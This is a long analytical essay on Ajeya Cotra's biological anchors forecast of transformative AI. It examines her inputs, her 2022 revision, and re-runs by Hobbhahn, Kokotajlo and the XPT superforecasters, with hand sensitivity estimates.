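When Filan asked which parameters mattered most, Cotra put the brain's FLOP per second first, because it enters every anchor in some form, and horizon length second. But horizon length comes out slightly ahead in the hand arithmetic. Varying the brain's FLOP per second across Carlsmith's range moves the median date by about 20 years, while varying horizon length across Cotra's own range moves it by about 25. She was judging partly by how many anchors an input affects, and horizon length affects only the neural network anchors and the genome anchor.

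Cotra's estimate of the brain's computation rests on a short argument. A synapse fires about once a second and does the equivalent of one to ten FLOP each time. There are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so the computation inside neurons adds little unless each neuron does a thousand times as much as a synapse. Most objections hold that the brain must do more computation somewhere, and she said that how convincing people find the argument depends a lot on their taste for this kind of reasoning. The step from brain to network is even less rigorous. Cotra subtracted about one OOM because a transformative model need not match a whole human, then added about two because engineered things tend to be worse than their natural counterparts, as cameras are worse than eyes. Together these adjustments give the tenfold efficiency multiplier.

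How much an input affects the forecast is separate from how well supported it is. In the report, as Hadshar quotes it, Cotra says her chip price forecast is the most likely of all her numbers to be "knowably mistaken". She accepts that others, such as the brain's computation, are far more uncertain in absolute terms. But the semiconductor industry already had better information on chip prices in its detailed cost forecasts, and she had neither read them nor interviewed a hardware expert.

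She trusted the price forecast to about 2040 and much less after that. The near-term part was based on foreseeable gains, mainly a one-time sixfold improvement from chips specialised for deep learning. More efficient communication between parts of the chip would contribute a factor of three, and lower-precision arithmetic a factor of two. The long-run part was based on an analogy with the previous 75 years, when price-performance had improved by 12 OOMs. She assumed half as much, 6 OOMs, over the next 80.

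Uncertainty about progress after 2040 has a limited effect on a median of 2050, because more than half of the 9-OOM gap is closed by 2040. If chips improved at half the default speed from 2040 on, the median would slip by two years, and if they stopped improving, by five. The same uncertainty matters far more to the conservative view, whose median is half a century later.

Cotra told Filan that algorithmic progress, to which she had given the least time, was probably the least well understood of the three trends. One of her two sources, from OpenAI, found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. The other was an older survey by Katja Grace covering games, factoring and other narrow problems. Cotra lengthened these halving times because researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark but not for a transformative model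 that nobody has trained. Hadshar estimates that this lengthened them by a factor of about 1.7. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment. She said she had basically nothing to go on for the ceilings on algorithmic progress.

Replacing Cotra's adjusted rate with the unadjusted 16-month halving time raises g from 0.36 to 0.47. Without the caps, this moves the median from 2050 to about 2044, but with the 3-OOM cap in place, the median doesn't move. Cotra told Filan that the results were more sensitive to the rate of progress than to the cap. That fits her default settings, where the logistic curves don't flatten fully until after 2060, but it isn't true for much faster rates. Measured trends are needed to determine how far off her rate was.

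### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra published *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, which moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. Her personal probability rose from about 15% to 35% by 2036, and she gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She had considered the 2020 model's output close to her overall view, and in 2022 she adjusted that view by judgment, so the ten-year shift is her estimate of the combined effect of several changes, not the output of a single spreadsheet run.

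The revision still works as a sensitivity test because most of the changes correspond to an input. She listed the changes that point to earlier dates roughly in order of importance, and the table keeps that order. The sizes in the last column are hand estimates at the default growth rate.

| Change | Direction | Input affected | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower bar: automating AI research is enough | Earlier | Network size, horizon length | 5 years per OOM of network size |
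| Efficient learning of new skills may be unnecessary | Earlier | Horizon length | 2.8 years per OOM |
| A separate anchor for a scaled-up language model | Earlier | Anchor weights | Depends on which anchors lose weight |
| Investment and AI itself speed up research | Earlier | All three growth rates | Depends on the new rates |
| Deep learning kept scaling | Earlier | Chance that every anchor is too low | About 1 year if that chance halves |
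| Some benchmarks fell faster than expected | Earlier | None directly | Cotra was unsure |
| Corrected chip prices for 2020 | Earlier | FLOP per dollar | Just under 3 years |
| Large networks need more data | Later | Scaling exponent α | About 2 years |
| Slow commercial use of language models | Later | None directly | Small |
| A $1 billion run by 2025 looks less likely | Later | Spending in 2025 | 1.5 years if the run costs $300 million |

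The chip correction is the easiest to check. Cotra had based her 2020 price on the V100, a 2018 Nvidia chip that was already being replaced. Its successor, the A100, did two to three times as much computation per dollar. She had also used the public rental price of about $1 an hour, while large companies pay two to three times less. And she had assumed that training runs use a third of a chip's theoretical speed, when about half had become achievable. She multiplied the three corrections, 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, to get 9.4, or 0.97 OOM. This raised the starting value for compute per dollar but did not change the 2.5-year halving time of its price.

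Dividing 0.97 OOM by 0.36 OOM a year gives 2.7 years. The low ends of her ranges give 2.2 years and the high ends 3.1. The published forecast gives nearly the same result. Its probability rises from 18% in 2036 to 46% in 2050, or two points a year, and an extra OOM adds about six points near the median, which is equivalent to three years. Even if the shift came entirely after spending reached its ceiling, when each OOM takes almost four years, it would be less than half of the ten years.

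Other changes push the forecast later and cancel much of that shift. DeepMind's Chinchilla results, published in 2022, showed that the training data a network needs grows in proportion to its parameters, which raises α from 0.8 to 1. If the curve still fits the existing measurements, that adds 0.7 OOM to the training requirement, or two years to the forecast.

Commenters on the post disputed even the direction of this change. One objected that the old recipe still works as well as it ever did, so discovering a better one can only reduce the compute needed for TAI. The reply was that the direction depends on what is held fixed. If TAI requires a given level of performance, Chinchilla lowers the compute needed to reach it. If TAI requires a network of a given size trained on the best amount of data for that size, as the biological anchors assume, the compute needed rises. Cotra's model fixes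 the size, so an improvement in training methods makes its forecast later, which the objector took as a sign that she was relying too heavily on brain size. That complaint seems fair, because such a model should treat an algorithmic advance as algorithmic progress rather than as an increase in the compute required.

A ten-year shift at 0.36 OOM a year requires 3.6 OOMs. The chip correction adds 1.0 and the data correction subtracts 0.7, so other changes must account for about 3.3, even before allowing for lower spending in 2025. Only the changes at the top of Cotra's list are big enough to do that.

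Cotra's first reason for the revision was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she pictured a model able to do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it enough to automate most of the work of machine learning research, because the resulting systems would soon improve AI to the point where it could automate science. In her example, if people would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, AI developers that speed up the field tenfold would need one. A model for one field should also be smaller than a model for all of them. Part of the ten-year shift in her forecast therefore comes from moving the threshold to an earlier event, which she expects to lead quickly to the old one, rather than from changes to the inputs.

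The lower bar led Cotra to shorter horizons. Her case for long horizons had rested on the need to learn new skills efficiently. In the 2021 interview she said certain evidence would change her mind, such as a model learning hour-long puzzles with sparse feedback using much less computation than an hour-long horizon implies. By 2022 she had seen little evidence of that kind, but she had changed her view on whether the first transformative models need to learn new skills efficiently at all. AI research offers a lot of written code to learn from and a clear space of small experiments to search, so models trained on short tasks might speed it up considerably.

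She then gave separate weight to the possibility that TAI takes about as much computation as scaling an ordinary language model up to brain size. This corresponds to a horizon of one subjective second, while the short-horizon anchor averages about 32 seconds. Lowering the short-horizon anchor by that difference of 1.5 OOMs would barely change the median, since most of the anchor already lies below the median. The new anchor's effect depends on which anchors its weight comes from. With the illustrative shares used earlier, moving all 15 percentage points of the long-horizon anchor's weight to short horizons lowers the median requirement by about 1.9 OOMs, which makes the median forecast five years earlier.

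One sufficient combination is that shift in weight (1.9 OOMs), a network half an OOM smaller (0.9) and a halving of the 10% chance that all anchors are too low (0.4), for a total of 3.2, though Cotra may have had a different mixture in mind. She could also have reached 2040 largely through the growth rates. With the corrected chip figures the gap is about 8 OOMs, and closing it by 2040 takes growth of 0.53 OOM a year, or 3.4-fold instead of 2.3-fold. She now expected profitable AI to attract more research money than past trends implied, and AI systems to do part of the research themselves, but she did not replace the old trends with new numbers. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten's retrospective noticed that none of her updates simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, the input she had studied least. Another reader, under Cotra's post, asked whether she still used a doubling time of 2.5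 years when newer data suggested one year.

The revised probability of TAI rises by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 and by one point a year in the following decade, a drop that one commenter thought too steep. Cotra answered that spending was growing fast from a low base and could not keep doing so, because if TAI had not arrived by the 2040s or 50s, companies would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find it hard to go much higher. The commenter agreed that growth would slow at some point but replied that nobody can be sure it will slow right around 2040, and that uncertainty about the date would smooth the curve. Cotra's argument is another form of the model's spending ceiling, and as in the spreadsheet, it concentrates the probability in the years of fast growth.

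Cotra was not sure she had revised her forecast by the right amount. She wrote that a large change would make her earlier view look less reasonable, which gave her an incentive to move too little. She also wrote that most of her social circle already expected TAI soon, which pushed her toward moving too much.

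## Re-runs with a different compute requirement: weights, horizon length and efficiency

Cotra's 2022 revision considered several inputs together but did not re-run the model. Later that year, Marius Hobbhahn re-ran it after listing every disagreement with the 2020 report and changing the corresponding inputs in Cotra's code. Hobbhahn says that disagreements pointing to later dates would have been included too. This produced three sets of inputs: an aggressive one, a best guess, and a personal view that also allows for wars, pandemics and other things the model leaves out.

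| | Cotra, 2020 | Aggressive | Best guess | Personal view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Short-horizon anchor | 20% | 40% | 24% | 30% |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Medium-horizon anchor | 30% | 20% | 35% | 31% |
| Long-horizon anchor | 15% | 10% | 17% | 13% |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Efficiency multiplier, in OOMs | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
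| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1 to 1.3 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
| Chip price halving time | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 3 years |
| 10% chance by | About 2032 | Before 2025 | About 2025 | About 2028 |
| Median date | About 2052 | About 2032 | About 2036 | About 2041 |
| 75% chance by | About 2085 | About 2038 | About 2052 | About 2058 |

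Every column of weights adds up to 90%, so Hobbhahn kept Cotra's 10% for the case that all the anchors are too low. The best guess gives the three anchors with the lowest compute requirements (lifetime, short-horizon and genome) 35% between them, as Cotra did, but moves weight from the genome anchor to the other two.

Hobbhahn gave the genome anchor less weight because going from bytes of DNA to network parameters seemed implausible. Cotra also had doubts, because if a network needed only as many parameters as a genome has bytes, training one to learn new video games as fast as a person would have cost a little over $2 million in 2020, and several attempts at that kind of learning had already fallen short. Hobbhahn gave the evolution anchor less weight because today's training methods search far more efficiently than natural selection, and because AI systems can absorb human knowledge instead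 of evolving it.

### How much each change contributed

The re-run changed the requirement and the growth rates together, so the medians alone don't show which had the larger effect. The date-shift formula roughly separates the two effects. The estimates below are hand calculations, not model runs. They start from a 9-OOM gap and a 2050 median, convert weights to OOMs with the illustrative shares used earlier, and keep Cotra's spending assumptions.

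| Hand estimate | Aggressive | Best guess | Personal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement lowered by the efficiency multiplier | 3.6 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs | 2.2 OOMs |
| Requirement lowered by the anchor weights | 2.1 OOMs | 0.4 OOMs | 0.9 OOMs |
| Growth of effective compute per year | 0.50 OOM | 0.44 OOM | 0.43 OOM |
| Median if only the requirement changes | 2034 | 2041 | 2041 |
| Median if only the growth rates change | 2043 | 2046 | 2046 |
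| Median if both change | 2032 | 2039 | 2039 |
| Median Hobbhahn reports | 2032 | 2036 | 2041 |

In the best guess, the lower requirement brings the median forward by about nine years, and faster growth brings it forward by about four. Nearly all of the nine years comes from the efficiency multiplier. The table slightly overstates the multiplier's effect, because the lifetime anchor does not use it. The weights matter much only in the aggressive version, where short horizons get 40% of the total.

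The split also depends on the caps on algorithmic progress. With the medium-horizon anchor's cap of 3 OOMs, the best guess's faster algorithmic progress would hit the cap by about 2039, and a 9-OOM gap would then close around 2051. The new growth rates alone would not have brought the median forward. They help because the lower requirement moves the median to a date before the cap takes hold.

For the best guess, the formula gives a date three years later than the one Hobbhahn reports. About one of those years comes from counting algorithmic gains from 2020, since the faster rate adds an extra 0.4 OOM by 2025. Smaller changes that the published table omits may account for the rest. A close match with the personal view would be partly luck, because Hobbhahn tells readers to ignore that view's weights and look only at the final distribution.

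The median is 16 years earlier in the best guess than in Cotra's forecast, and the 75% point is 33 years earlier. The 75% point moves more because Cotra's lies in the 2080s, long after spending and algorithms have reached their ceilings, so each OOM cut from the requirement saves far more years there than in the 2040s.

Hobbhahn has since moved to earlier dates. In a December 2023 note, he put the median at 2030 or earlier and called even the aggressive version too conservative. He also withdrew the assumption of slower chip progress, the only change that had pointed to later dates.

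### How large a network has to be

The best guess uses an efficiency multiplier of −0.5, which lets a transformative model run on about a third of the brain's computation, while Cotra's +1 requires ten times the brain's. Hobbhahn argues that people, unlike machines, see little data, take it in one moment at a time, and cannot learn in parallel with copies of themselves, so the human brain may be larger than it would need to be if data were plentiful.

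The model's own numbers give this argument some support. The short-horizon anchor has a median of 10³¹ FLOP, which would give a network that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second 10¹⁵ seconds of experience. That is a million times what a person gets by the age of 32. Cotra's formula includes the compute for all that data and still assumes the network needs ten times as much compute to run as a brain. On Hobbhahn's view, that much data should allow the network to be smaller.

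The brain's tight energy budget points the other way, since it may have forced evolution to make brains very efficient. Hobbhahn acknowledges this reading and says there are others. The argument about data is also qualitative. It supports a lower multiplier but doesn't settle whether the right figure is −0.5 or +0.5, a difference of five years in the median.

Cotra put machine learning at "~2.5 OOM worse" than the brain, give or take one order of magnitude, based on comparisons such as a dialysis machine with a kidney, a solar panel with a leaf, and the power use of Nvidia's V100 chip with that of the brain. Most of these comparisons have little to do with the machine-learning algorithms of 2020. In *Open Thread 422*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander relays an argument from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, that the comparisons would have given much the same answer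 20 years earlier or later.

The 2.5 in this objection and the +1 in Hobbhahn's table come from different stages of one estimate. The 2.5 is the penalty for engineering things less well than nature does, which Cotra put at about two OOMs in her 2021 interview. She subtracted one OOM because the model need not match a whole human, which leaves roughly the +1, and only the +1 enters the calculation. Replacing it with 2.5 would add 2.7 OOMs to the neural network anchors and delay the median by seven or eight years.

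Schneider-Joseph's point matters because the model needs a requirement for a particular year. At a halving time of 2.5 years, 20 years of algorithmic progress cut the requirement by 2.4 OOMs, equivalent to nearly seven years at the default growth rate. An argument that gives the same multiplier for 2000, 2020 and 2040 therefore leaves the starting point uncertain by at least that much. One comparison does depend on the date, since chips around 2000 were roughly 3 OOMs less power-efficient than the V100, but the model counts hardware progress separately, through the price of computation.

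The objection also applies to the lifetime anchor. A brief survey by Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's technical advisers, found that human artefacts use 1 to 3 OOMs more energy than their natural counterparts and cost 3 to 5 OOMs more to manufacture. Cotra likened running a brain to energy use and a lifetime of learning to manufacture. This analogy is one of her reasons for multiplying the lifetime anchor by 1,000.

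Cotra did make one check that depended on the date. Her framework implies that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she found this not obviously inconsistent with what those models could do. This comparison can rule out extreme multipliers, but it probably can't distinguish +1 from −0.5.

### Changes that cancel and changes that add up

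The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes the strongest claim for the importance of the compute requirement, calling it "by far the biggest cruxy input" in a comment on Hadshar's comparison. If he keeps all of Cotra's other inputs but substitutes a compute distribution he finds reasonable, the median is around 2030. He added that a more extreme distribution than Cotra's could push the date arbitrarily far into the future.

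Five years of growth at 0.36 OOM a year closes 1.8 OOMs of the gap, so for a median of 2030 the compute requirement has to fall by about 7 OOMs, from nearly 10³⁵ FLOP to around 10²⁸, the median of the lifetime anchor. Changing the anchor weights alone could do this only by putting nearly all the weight on the lifetime anchor, because putting it all on the short-horizon anchor lowers the median by just 3.5 OOMs. Combining that short-horizon weighting with a network that needs a tenth as much compute to run as the brain, as in Hobbhahn's aggressive version, lowers the median by another 3.6 OOMs, which is enough. Kokotajlo had not published a full case for his distribution. When another commenter asked for one, he pointed to a short summary from 2021 and some posts on narrower points.

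Hadshar agreed that the requirement is the more subjective input and matters more to the result. But she pointed out that the growth inputs are negligible only for someone who already shares Kokotajlo's view of the requirement. Halving the growth rate delays the forecast by five years if the gap is 1.8 OOMs, and by 25 years if it is Cotra's 9 OOMs.

Astral Codex Ten's finding that the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same estimate is compatible with Kokotajlo's claim. Dropping the other five anchors removes 35 points of weight mostly below the median and 25 points mostly above it, so the two losses nearly cancel. Kokotajlo's change shifts the whole distribution in one direction, so nothing offsets it.

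Hobbhahn's best guess includes both kinds of change. Its weights shift the requirement by only 0.4 OOM, because adding weight to the low-compute anchors and cutting it from the genome anchor have nearly offsetting effects. Its lower multiplier shifts all three neural network anchors in the same direction.

The retrospective's other claim, that differences in horizon length hardly register beside the twelve OOMs to be crossed, holds up less well. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are 7 OOMs apart, more than half of the twelve. How many years that represents depends on the growth rate:

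| Growth of effective compute | Years between the short- and long-horizon anchors |
|---|---|
| Default rate, no ceilings | 19 |
| Default rate with the model's ceilings | About 25 |
| 10.7-fold a year, which Astral Codex Ten gives as the recent rate | 7 |

The ceilings widen the difference because the short-horizon median comes within reach around 2038, while spending is still rising fast, and the long-horizon median only around 2063. Horizon length therefore matters a great deal at Cotra's rates. The claim that it matters little is more defensible at the recent rate, though a seven-year gap is still wide when the forecast date is only a few years away.

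Astral Codex Ten also tries to work out which horizon is right. It cites METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can finish. By early 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and were working through tasks that take hours, so the blog rules out the anchor for horizons of seconds. It also considers horizons of years unlikely, because most human projects take less time or can be split into parts that do.

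METR's measurements, however, concern the length of the finished task, while Cotra's horizon length concerns the training examples. These can be much shorter than the task, as they were for the Dota bot, so a system that completes an hour of work did not necessarily need hour-long examples. Training a brain-sized network with an hour-long horizon would take more than 10³³ FLOP, far more than any run so far. Systems that can do an hour of work must therefore either be much smaller than a brain or have learned mostly from shorter examples. Both explanations lower the compute requirement, so METR's evidence favours the short-horizon anchor.

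### Whether to average the anchors, and how wide to make them

All of these re-runs keep Cotra's weighted average of the anchors. David Roodman objected to the averaging in an April 2020 review, written before the report's release, because it ignores that rival estimates of one quantity must agree. Standard Bayesian practice is to multiply their distributions together and rescale the result.

Multiplying two bell curves that barely overlap instead produces a single curve in the gap between them, centred on the value least unlikely under both. If the short- and long-horizon anchors had equal widths, their product would peak halfway between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP on a log scale, at about 3 × 10³⁴, which is also the median of the medium-horizon anchor.

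The same calculation for all six anchors, again with equal widths, gives about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP. That is half an OOM below the median of Cotra's mixture and brings the date forward by little more than a year. The spread changes much more. Six curves with a standard deviation of 5 OOMs each would combine into one with a standard deviation of about 2 OOMs, which would remove most of the probability of very early and very late dates.

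Several readers of Roodman's review thought he had misunderstood the anchors. Cotra assigns each one a probability of describing the first TAI that becomes possible to train. Short and long horizons cannot both be right about that, so multiplying them is meaningless. One reader noted that Cotra leaves the evolution anchor as a soft upper bound instead of a best estimate, so it makes no allowance for how much better modern training might be than natural selection. These replies are convincing as a reading of her model. Roodman wanted the least implausible way to reconcile the anchors and did not press for mechanical multiplication. He came to favour a single framework with two levels of training. A network adjusts its parameters at one level, as an animal learns during its life, while researchers search over network designs at the other, as evolution searched over brain designs.

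The width of each anchor is a separate choice. A commenter on Cotra's draft thought the comparison between networks and brains should have a standard deviation of 3 to 5 OOMs, because brains are much more densely interconnected than the networks of 2020. That comparison enters the neural network anchors nearly twice, so this input alone would give their training computation a standard deviation of 5.4 to 9 OOMs.

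Cotra replied that she had worked backwards. She aimed for about 5 orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side of each anchor, then divided it between network size and the scaling of training data, giving more to whichever seemed less certain. She conceded that the division was somewhat arbitrary. She did not go wider because the anchors would then overlap. A brain-sized anchor that allows for very small networks covers the range of the lifetime anchor, and one that allows for very large networks covers the range of the evolution anchor or goes beyond it.

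Widening an anchor around a fixed centre barely changes the median, since probability spreads in both directions, but it has a much larger effect on the probability of early dates. If the medium-horizon anchor were a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 OOMs, it would put about 7% of its probability below 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly what a very expensive training run could use in the mid-2020s. With a standard deviation of 9 OOMs, it would put about 20% there, before any discount for low requirements.

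### When the requirement may lie above every anchor

Cotra based the weights of the two anchors that require the most compute on two judgments. She thought it 90% likely that the computation of evolution, or less, would be enough, and 80% likely that the long-horizon anchor's requirement, or less, would be. The evolution anchor's 10% is the difference between these figures, and the long-horizon anchor's 15% is what remains of the 80% after subtracting the weights of the less demanding anchors. She could see how someone might lower the 80% to about a third. If the 90% stayed the same, the evolution anchor's weight would rise to 57%, and the median would fall at roughly that anchor's 30th percentile, some time in the second half of the century.

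Cotra gave two main reasons for the 90%. First, animals' nervous systems together performed more computation in every second of evolution than the entire AlphaStar training run used, so if training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar ought to be about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Second, the evolution anchor allows for a training run almost 20 OOMs larger than anyone could afford in 2020. Few experts consider what a run of that size might achieve, and she doubted they could be confident it would fail.

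*Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* (April 2022), which later won a prize in a contest for criticism, challenges this part of the model. Lin doubts that the architectures of 2022 would scale to human-level AI at any affordable size. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) summarizes her argument. Brains send signals forward and backward at once, update their state by more complicated rules than networks do, and change their architecture during life. Researchers could in principle find such a design by repeating evolution's search, but they cannot yet specify a space of designs that is sure to contain a working brain and small enough to search. Without one, the computation evolution used is not an upper bound on what researchers would need. Lin could imagine the necessary breakthroughs taking much longer than 30 years.

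In a comment on *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, the post in which Lin shared her review, one reader reduced the dispute to a single number, the probability that the brain has some ingredient outside the reach of these methods. By this account, Lin puts it at about 50% and Cotra at 10%, and the commenter thought even 5% generous. Lowering it from 10% to 5% in the model brings the median forward by a little over a year. At 50%, the forecast has no median this century unless that 50% shrinks over time, as Cotra's own 10% does in her spreadsheet. The anchors together hold only half of the probability, so the forecast cannot reach 50% until every one of them is certain to be affordable.

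The commenter thought the difference came down to intuition. Events since have favoured the lower figures, because the gains in AI since 2020 have come largely from more computation and better algorithms of the same general kind. Astral Codex Ten finds that the sort of shift the critics expected had not occurred by 2026. That counts against Lin's doubts about scaling more than against her point about search, which is untested because nobody has tried to repeat evolution.

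Other critics disputed the size of the evolution anchor, and Ahuja and Schmidt collected their estimates. Ahuja and Schmidt had originally planned to estimate the compute needed to simulate an environment for the evolving animals, which Cotra's estimate omits, but they gave up after about 20 hours.

| Approach | Evolution anchor |
|---|---|
| Cotra: all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP |
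| Nuño Sempere: add a simulated environment, from Minecraft's level of detail to a weather model's | Still 10⁴¹ FLOP (adds at most about 4 × 10²⁹) |
| A blogger writing as Meandering Moose: simulate every molecule | 10⁶⁰ FLOP |
| Ege Erdil: convert the Earth's energy budget into computation | 10⁴⁵ FLOP |
| Ahuja and Schmidt: the same energy at the efficiency of a living body | About 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP |

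Erdil began with the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ joules that the Earth takes in and radiates each year. He converted this energy into a maximum number of operations using Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. He then subtracted several orders of magnitude because real systems fall far short of that limit and most of the energy never went into evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the rate at which a human brain or body turns energy into computation, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP for the brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ for the body. They regard these as upper bounds, since most organisms probably process information less efficiently than people do. Their work was published as a draft after two months of part-time research.

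These estimates span 20 OOMs, but choosing among them barely changes the median. With the illustrative shares used earlier, only about 15% of the evolution anchor's distribution lies below the median requirement, which is 1.5 percentage points of the total at a weight of 10%. Raising the anchor to 10⁶⁰ FLOP, or any other figure that is out of reach, removes those 1.5 points and delays the median by about eight months. Ahuja and Schmidt's reduction brings the median forward by about a month. The chance of TAI by 2100 is more sensitive and could fall by about five points, because around half of the evolution anchor's range is affordable by then in the default model. A commenter on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* (2022), Sempere's post about the missing environment, similarly argued that how quickly the anchor gets cheaper does not undermine Cotra's report, because no project will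 ever come close to spending that much.

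## Re-runs with other forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress

The re-runs by Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo changed the forecast mostly by lowering the compute requirement. Another re-run kept Cotra's requirement and replaced only the trends that determine how much compute a project can afford. It took the new trends from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had predicted accurately in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on existential risk and related subjects. They worked in teams, argued in writing, and could win prizes for good explanations.

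Three of the tournament's questions came close to inputs of the biological anchors model, though none asked about the model itself. They covered the lowest price of a given processing speed, the compute cost of the largest AI experiment, and the improvement in training efficiency on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test. Each was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters. Hadshar, working with the Institute, used the group's median answers for 2024 as starting values. She inferred constant growth rates from the medians for 2024 and 2050 for prices and spending, and from those for 2024 and 2030 for algorithms. She then entered the results in a copy of Cotra's spreadsheet.

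The last column below is a hand estimate of how much each XPT value would change effective compute in 2050 if it alone replaced Cotra's.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters | Effective compute in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | −1.0 OOM |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | −1.8 OOMs |
| Chip price halving time | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | −1.2 OOMs |
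| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | +0.4 OOM |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | +0.5 OOM at most |
| All five together | | | −3.6 OOMs |

These inputs move the model's median from about 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar also ran aggressive and conservative versions, using the 5th and 95th percentile answers.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
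|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | About 2050 |
| XPT, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| XPT, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| XPT, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

Hadshar's companion post on the same tournament, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, instead puts the median for this run at about 2080. The published probabilities fit the later date better. The run gives 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% in 2088.

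Hadshar treats the aggressive and conservative versions as a 90% confidence interval for the median. This interval is probably too wide for the three trends, because each version sets prices, spending and algorithmic progress to extreme values at the same time. If the trends were independent, all three would be that extreme in the same direction only about once in 8,000 cases. The interval is too narrow for the date of TAI, because it leaves out any disagreement with Cotra about the requirement.

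The experts' median inputs were closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, by around an order of magnitude, but the two sets gave similar outputs. Only the experts' most aggressive inputs gave a higher probability than Cotra's, 51% by 2050. Between 14 and 21 experts answered each question, and only five or six of them specialised in AI.

### Where the forty years come from

The date-shift formula accounts for about nine of the forty years. The XPT rates add up to 0.30 OOM a year (0.04 from spending, 0.07 from chip prices and 0.19 from algorithms), compared with 0.36 by default. The much cheaper training run, partly offset by more FLOP per dollar, widens the 2025 gap from 9 OOMs to 10.1. At 0.30 OOM a year, that gap closes 34 years later, in 2059.

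Most of the other thirty years come from Cotra's cap on algorithmic progress. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than she did, which without a cap would have nearly made up for slower chips and spending. But the medium-horizon anchor allows only 3 OOMs of algorithmic gains, and at a halving time of 1.6 years algorithms reach that limit by about 2041. After that, only chips and spending close the gap, at 0.11 OOM a year. They must supply 7.1 OOMs over the whole period, which takes 65 years and puts the median in 2090. The same calculation gives 2081 if the default gap is 8 OOMs instead of 9, and 2072 if the gap stays at 9 OOMs but the cap is 5. The late date therefore depends on Cotra's cap, which she had almost no evidence for, as well as on the tournament's forecasts.

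Cotra's spending ceiling of 1% of GDP has no effect on the XPT path, where the largest training run in 2050 costs about $300 million, less than a thousandth of the ceiling.

The probability then climbs slowly because each extra OOM of compute adds only about six percentage points near the median, so growth of 0.11 OOM a year adds about 0.65 points a year. The published figures rise slightly faster, by 0.75 points a year from 2050 to 2070 and 0.83 from 2070 to 2100. Some of the difference comes from the long-horizon and evolution anchors, which have higher caps, and some arises because Cotra gradually reduces the 10% she reserved for the case that every anchor is too low.

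According to Hadshar, spending growth contributed most to the difference, followed by the chip price trend. The hand estimates give the same order. In 2050, Cotra's path allows a training run costing about $500 billion, over 1,600 times the XPT figure, while a dollar buys about seven times as many FLOP on her path as on the XPT path. Replacing only the XPT spending path with Cotra's brings the median forward from 2090 to about 2063. Replacing only the chip price trend brings it forward to about 2070.

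The separate effects in the first table sum to about −3.1 OOMs, smaller in magnitude than the full run's −3.6, because the two spending inputs interact. Without the $1 trillion ceiling, Cotra's spending in 2050 would be about 0.3 OOM higher. A slower doubling time or a smaller starting run must first offset this excess before it lowers spending below the ceiling. When both inputs change together, the excess is offset only once.

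### Questions that did not match the inputs

None of the tournament's questions exactly matched an input to Cotra's model. For chips, the forecasters predicted the retail price of a widely used processor at its release. Cotra's revised figure of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar allows for the discounts that large companies get, which Hadshar thinks explain most of the gap with the XPT figure. Cotra's price trend also includes gains from specialising chips for deep learning, which the forecasters had no reason to count because those gains were irrelevant to the tournament question.

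One team also reported that five of its eight forecasters had relied on an outdated Wikipedia table and predicted future chip prices higher than those already achieved. This error affects the growth rate as well as the starting value, because Hadshar inferred the rate from the answers for 2024 and 2050. A forecaster who gives too high a price for 2024 and a sensible one for 2050 appears to expect faster progress than they do.

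The spending question included unreleased models, but the forecasters' explanations never mention them. Cotra had argued that the most expensive training run at any time is probably unreleased and costs two to eight times as much as the largest public one. Multiplying the XPT figure by two to eight gives $70 million to $280 million, the top of which is close to the $300 million in her conservative inputs.

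The two sides also reasoned differently about spending. Cotra worked backwards from what a company could raise if it expected to train a transformative model. Most of the superforecasters applied a modest multiplier to current costs. They noted that the largest runs had cost around $10 million for several years, that Meta and Google were cutting costs, and that language models might run short of training text. Some expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce the cost of a run rather than make larger runs possible. This view has a large effect in a model that multiplies the three trends together, because it makes progress in chips and algorithms a reason for lower spending. A minority argued more like Cotra, citing competition between rich companies or a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

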